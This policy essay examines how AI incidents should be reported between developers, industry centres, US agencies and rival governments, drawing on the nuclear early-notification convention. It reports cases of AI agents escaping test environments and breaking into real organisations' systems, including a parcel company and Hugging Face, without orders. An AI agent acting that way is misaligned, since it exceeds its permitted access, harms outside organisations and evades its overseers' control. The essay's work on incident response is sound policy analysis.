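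The group also considered telling the government safer than telling other companies. So the developer could have named the package server only to the government desk and the server's maker, and told the other developers to check every machine that fetches software for their agents. That advice would have been sound at both 06:30 and 15:50. But checking every such machine takes longer than checking one named product, so if attackers are already using the flaw, naming the product may be worth the legal risk.

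### Channels between companies

The Frontier Model Forum has the most direct channel between the largest developers. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all signed an agreement that year to share information. According to the Forum's slides for the NIST workshop, they share three kinds:

- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses:** flaws in the models that people could exploit, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning
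- **Threats:** attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, including methods of attack and technical indicators
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking

The 06:30 warning doesn't fit this list well. Nobody attacked the developer's model, and the agent escaped through a gap in the test environment rather than in the model. The closest category is advanced hacking ability, but other developers mainly need to know what the agent did without instructions and how it escaped. The Forum could add control incidents as a fourth category. It has published little about how often members use the channel or how quickly warnings arrive.

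The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, but its warning about accidentally triggering reporting duties applies to channels like its own. If a deadline ran from the moment a company had reason to suspect an incident, it might start running for a developer that received the 06:30 warning before the developer had checked its own logs. The developer's lawyers might then prefer that it received no warnings at all. Legislators could avoid this by stating that neither sending nor receiving a warning starts the deadline running. If the developer checked its logs and found a reportable incident of its own, the normal duty should still apply.

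MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme with a wider membership, AI Incident Sharing, in October 2024. It did so with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and members receive the reports with identifying details removed. Organisations that submit an incident may be considered for membership.

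MITRE doesn't appear to publish how many incidents members have exchanged, but its ATLAS catalogue gives some idea of what kinds they might be. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 89 real-world attacks on machine learning, drawn from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. A channel built around attacks is less suited to ordinary malfunctions. Removing identifying details also makes it harder for recipients to ask the sender questions, so the scheme is more useful for learning than for urgent warnings.

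### Sector centres and the plan for an AI one

In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry warn each other through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Most are non-profits funded by their members. The US government called for them in 1998, and the financial industry opened the first in 1999. When attackers flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks used their centre to exchange technical details of the attacks.

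The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the administration was making progress, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that he described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. In early December there was still no public sign that the centre had opened.

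It isn't settled whether AI needs its own centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres, which would benefit IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre. The argument is still a good one for victims, because a bank or a hospital already knows its own sector's centre and is unlikely to join one for AI developers. But the existing centres specialise in attacks by people and may have nobody who can interpret an agent's logs. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the AI-ISAC include AI companies and that government, companies and non-profits hold regular exercises together. A small centre for developers that passes warnings to the existing ones would probably work better than either arrangement alone.

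Legal protection is a problem here too. The Department of Homeland Security has created a council, ANCHOR-CI, in which government and operators of critical infrastructure can discuss threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council's charter omits the liability protections that participants had under its predecessor. Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, said that companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly.

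In July 2026 the White House announced another group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

A developer with an alert to send could contact any of several government offices. CISA has the closest ties with the companies that run critical infrastructure, but it is not a member of the Super Intelligence Force. According to experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), the Force could struggle to work with those companies as a result.

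In August the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed declaring AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency for cyber threats. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the 16 existing sectors get free services such as real-time threat intelligence and help with incident response. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that choosing a lead agency for AI would start a turf war. The government could solve the developer's problem without settling that dispute by publishing one phone number and having whoever answers inform the other agencies.

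### The federal guide and the people affected

The October guide by NIST, NSA and CISA lists three practices under "Report": coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. The agencies also advise companies to rehearse reporting and to set severity scores for control incidents in advance. But they leave common severity scores to future work, so two developers with identical breakouts could disagree about whom to notify.

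The NSA (2026) press release adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the guide's definition doesn't require any outside effect. A developer that relied on the press release might not tell the government about an agent that escaped its test environment but didn't reach anyone else's systems.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guide for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes has a commercial interest in this criticism, as co-founder of a company that sells incident response, but there is a lot to support it. The guide is voluntary, so it gives the parcel company no right to be warned. Hugging Face had to discover and stop the attack on its own systems without warning from OpenAI.

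Many other victims may never have received a call. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is speculation, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four serious cases. Still, a company that didn't notice an agent entering its systems wouldn't know to ask the developer for the logs.

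The guide recommends a channel for affected third parties to report to the developer. A next version could also tell developers what to give these parties in return, such as a list of every system and account the agent touched, the relevant part of the logs, and a person to contact until they finish their own investigations.

It is also often unclear who should send the warning. In the parcel case, the developer was running the test itself. But in the pharmacy case, only the chain knew the patient, while the agent's developer knew which other pharmacies used the agent, and the supplier of the scanning software knew who else had the faulty version. Each of them could reasonably have expected another to send the warning.

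NIST's Internal Report 8621, on the May workshop of more than 400 people, lists incident information sharing and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guide to cyber incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focused on harm to national security and public safety. The pharmacy overdose might fall outside that focus, although responsibility for sending a warning is least clear in cases like it.

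### Alerts between governments

If the parcel company were in another country, its government might want to know whether a foreign state was behind the break-in. The US and China are the most important pair, because most of the leading developers are in one or the other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September.

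The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but little new is known about the channel. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government appears to have disclosed who answers the channel, which incidents it covers or whether anyone has used it.

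An alert channel is useful only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, for example, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Defense Secretary.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Johnson lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations over the summer, so the promise doesn't cover some of the developers most likely to have incidents to report.

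### What a state would tell a rival

A government has to weigh what the other side could do to help against what it would learn.

| What a government has discovered | Reason to tell a rival | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| An agent from its country has entered the rival's systems without orders | The rival may take it for a deliberate attack | It admits a failure |
| An AI-driven worm is spreading in both countries | The rival can help to stop it | Few, once the rival can see it too |
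| AI has found a flaw in software that both use | Both can fix it | Its own spies may want to use the flaw |
| Someone has stolen a model's weights | The thief may attack both | The rival may be the thief |
| An agent escaped inside a closed laboratory | The rival could avoid the same failure | It reveals how capable and how poorly controlled the model is |

The first two cases are the most promising, because the rival will probably notice the event anyway and the main danger is that it will misinterpret it. In the last case, a government loses almost nothing by staying silent, so rivals are unlikely to use a channel to share the near-misses from which developers could learn most.

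Even in the first case, the rival has reason to doubt the warning, since a state that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The warning should therefore contain details the rival can check and use, such as the addresses the agent is working from and the time the developer will shut it down. If the activity stops then, the rival still can't be sure that nobody ordered it, but it has less reason to retaliate.

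The two countries' officials would have some common ground. China manages emergencies in four phases, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) found that the safety policies of leading AI developers fit the prevention and monitoring phases. CNAS also recommended discussing real-time incident response with adversaries. In such talks, officials could agree on what an alert should contain before either country has an embarrassing incident to report.

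### The nuclear precedent

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the US, China and Russia have all joined.

The convention requires a state to give notice only if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Further details, such as the assumed cause, the weather and the likely course of the release, follow as they become available. Each state names a contact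 point for alerts, and the IAEA keeps its own open around the clock.

The IAEA also tests the system with exercises. Some check only whether the contact points respond, and others are much larger. In June 2025, more than 70 countries took part in one that simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear plant.

The convention doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily. No one can force a state to admit an accident, either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that seemed to come from the southern Urals, and Russia denied that any of its facilities was responsible. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so it's debatable whether the convention required a report.

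An AI version would be harder to enforce. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation and use the wind to trace it back, but an agent's traffic may pass through servers in several countries, which makes its source harder to trace. Governments also supervise their nuclear plants closely, whereas a private developer may take weeks to find a breakout in its own logs, and its government can't report a breakout it doesn't know about. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, so each pair of countries would have to maintain its own line of communication.

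Much of the convention would still transfer to AI. The US and China could limit the duty to notify to incidents that have reached, or are likely to reach, the other country's systems, and leave out military AI at first. The easiest first step would be for each country to set up a desk staffed at all hours and make a monthly test call to the other's. Neither would have to disclose anything about its models to answer a test call.
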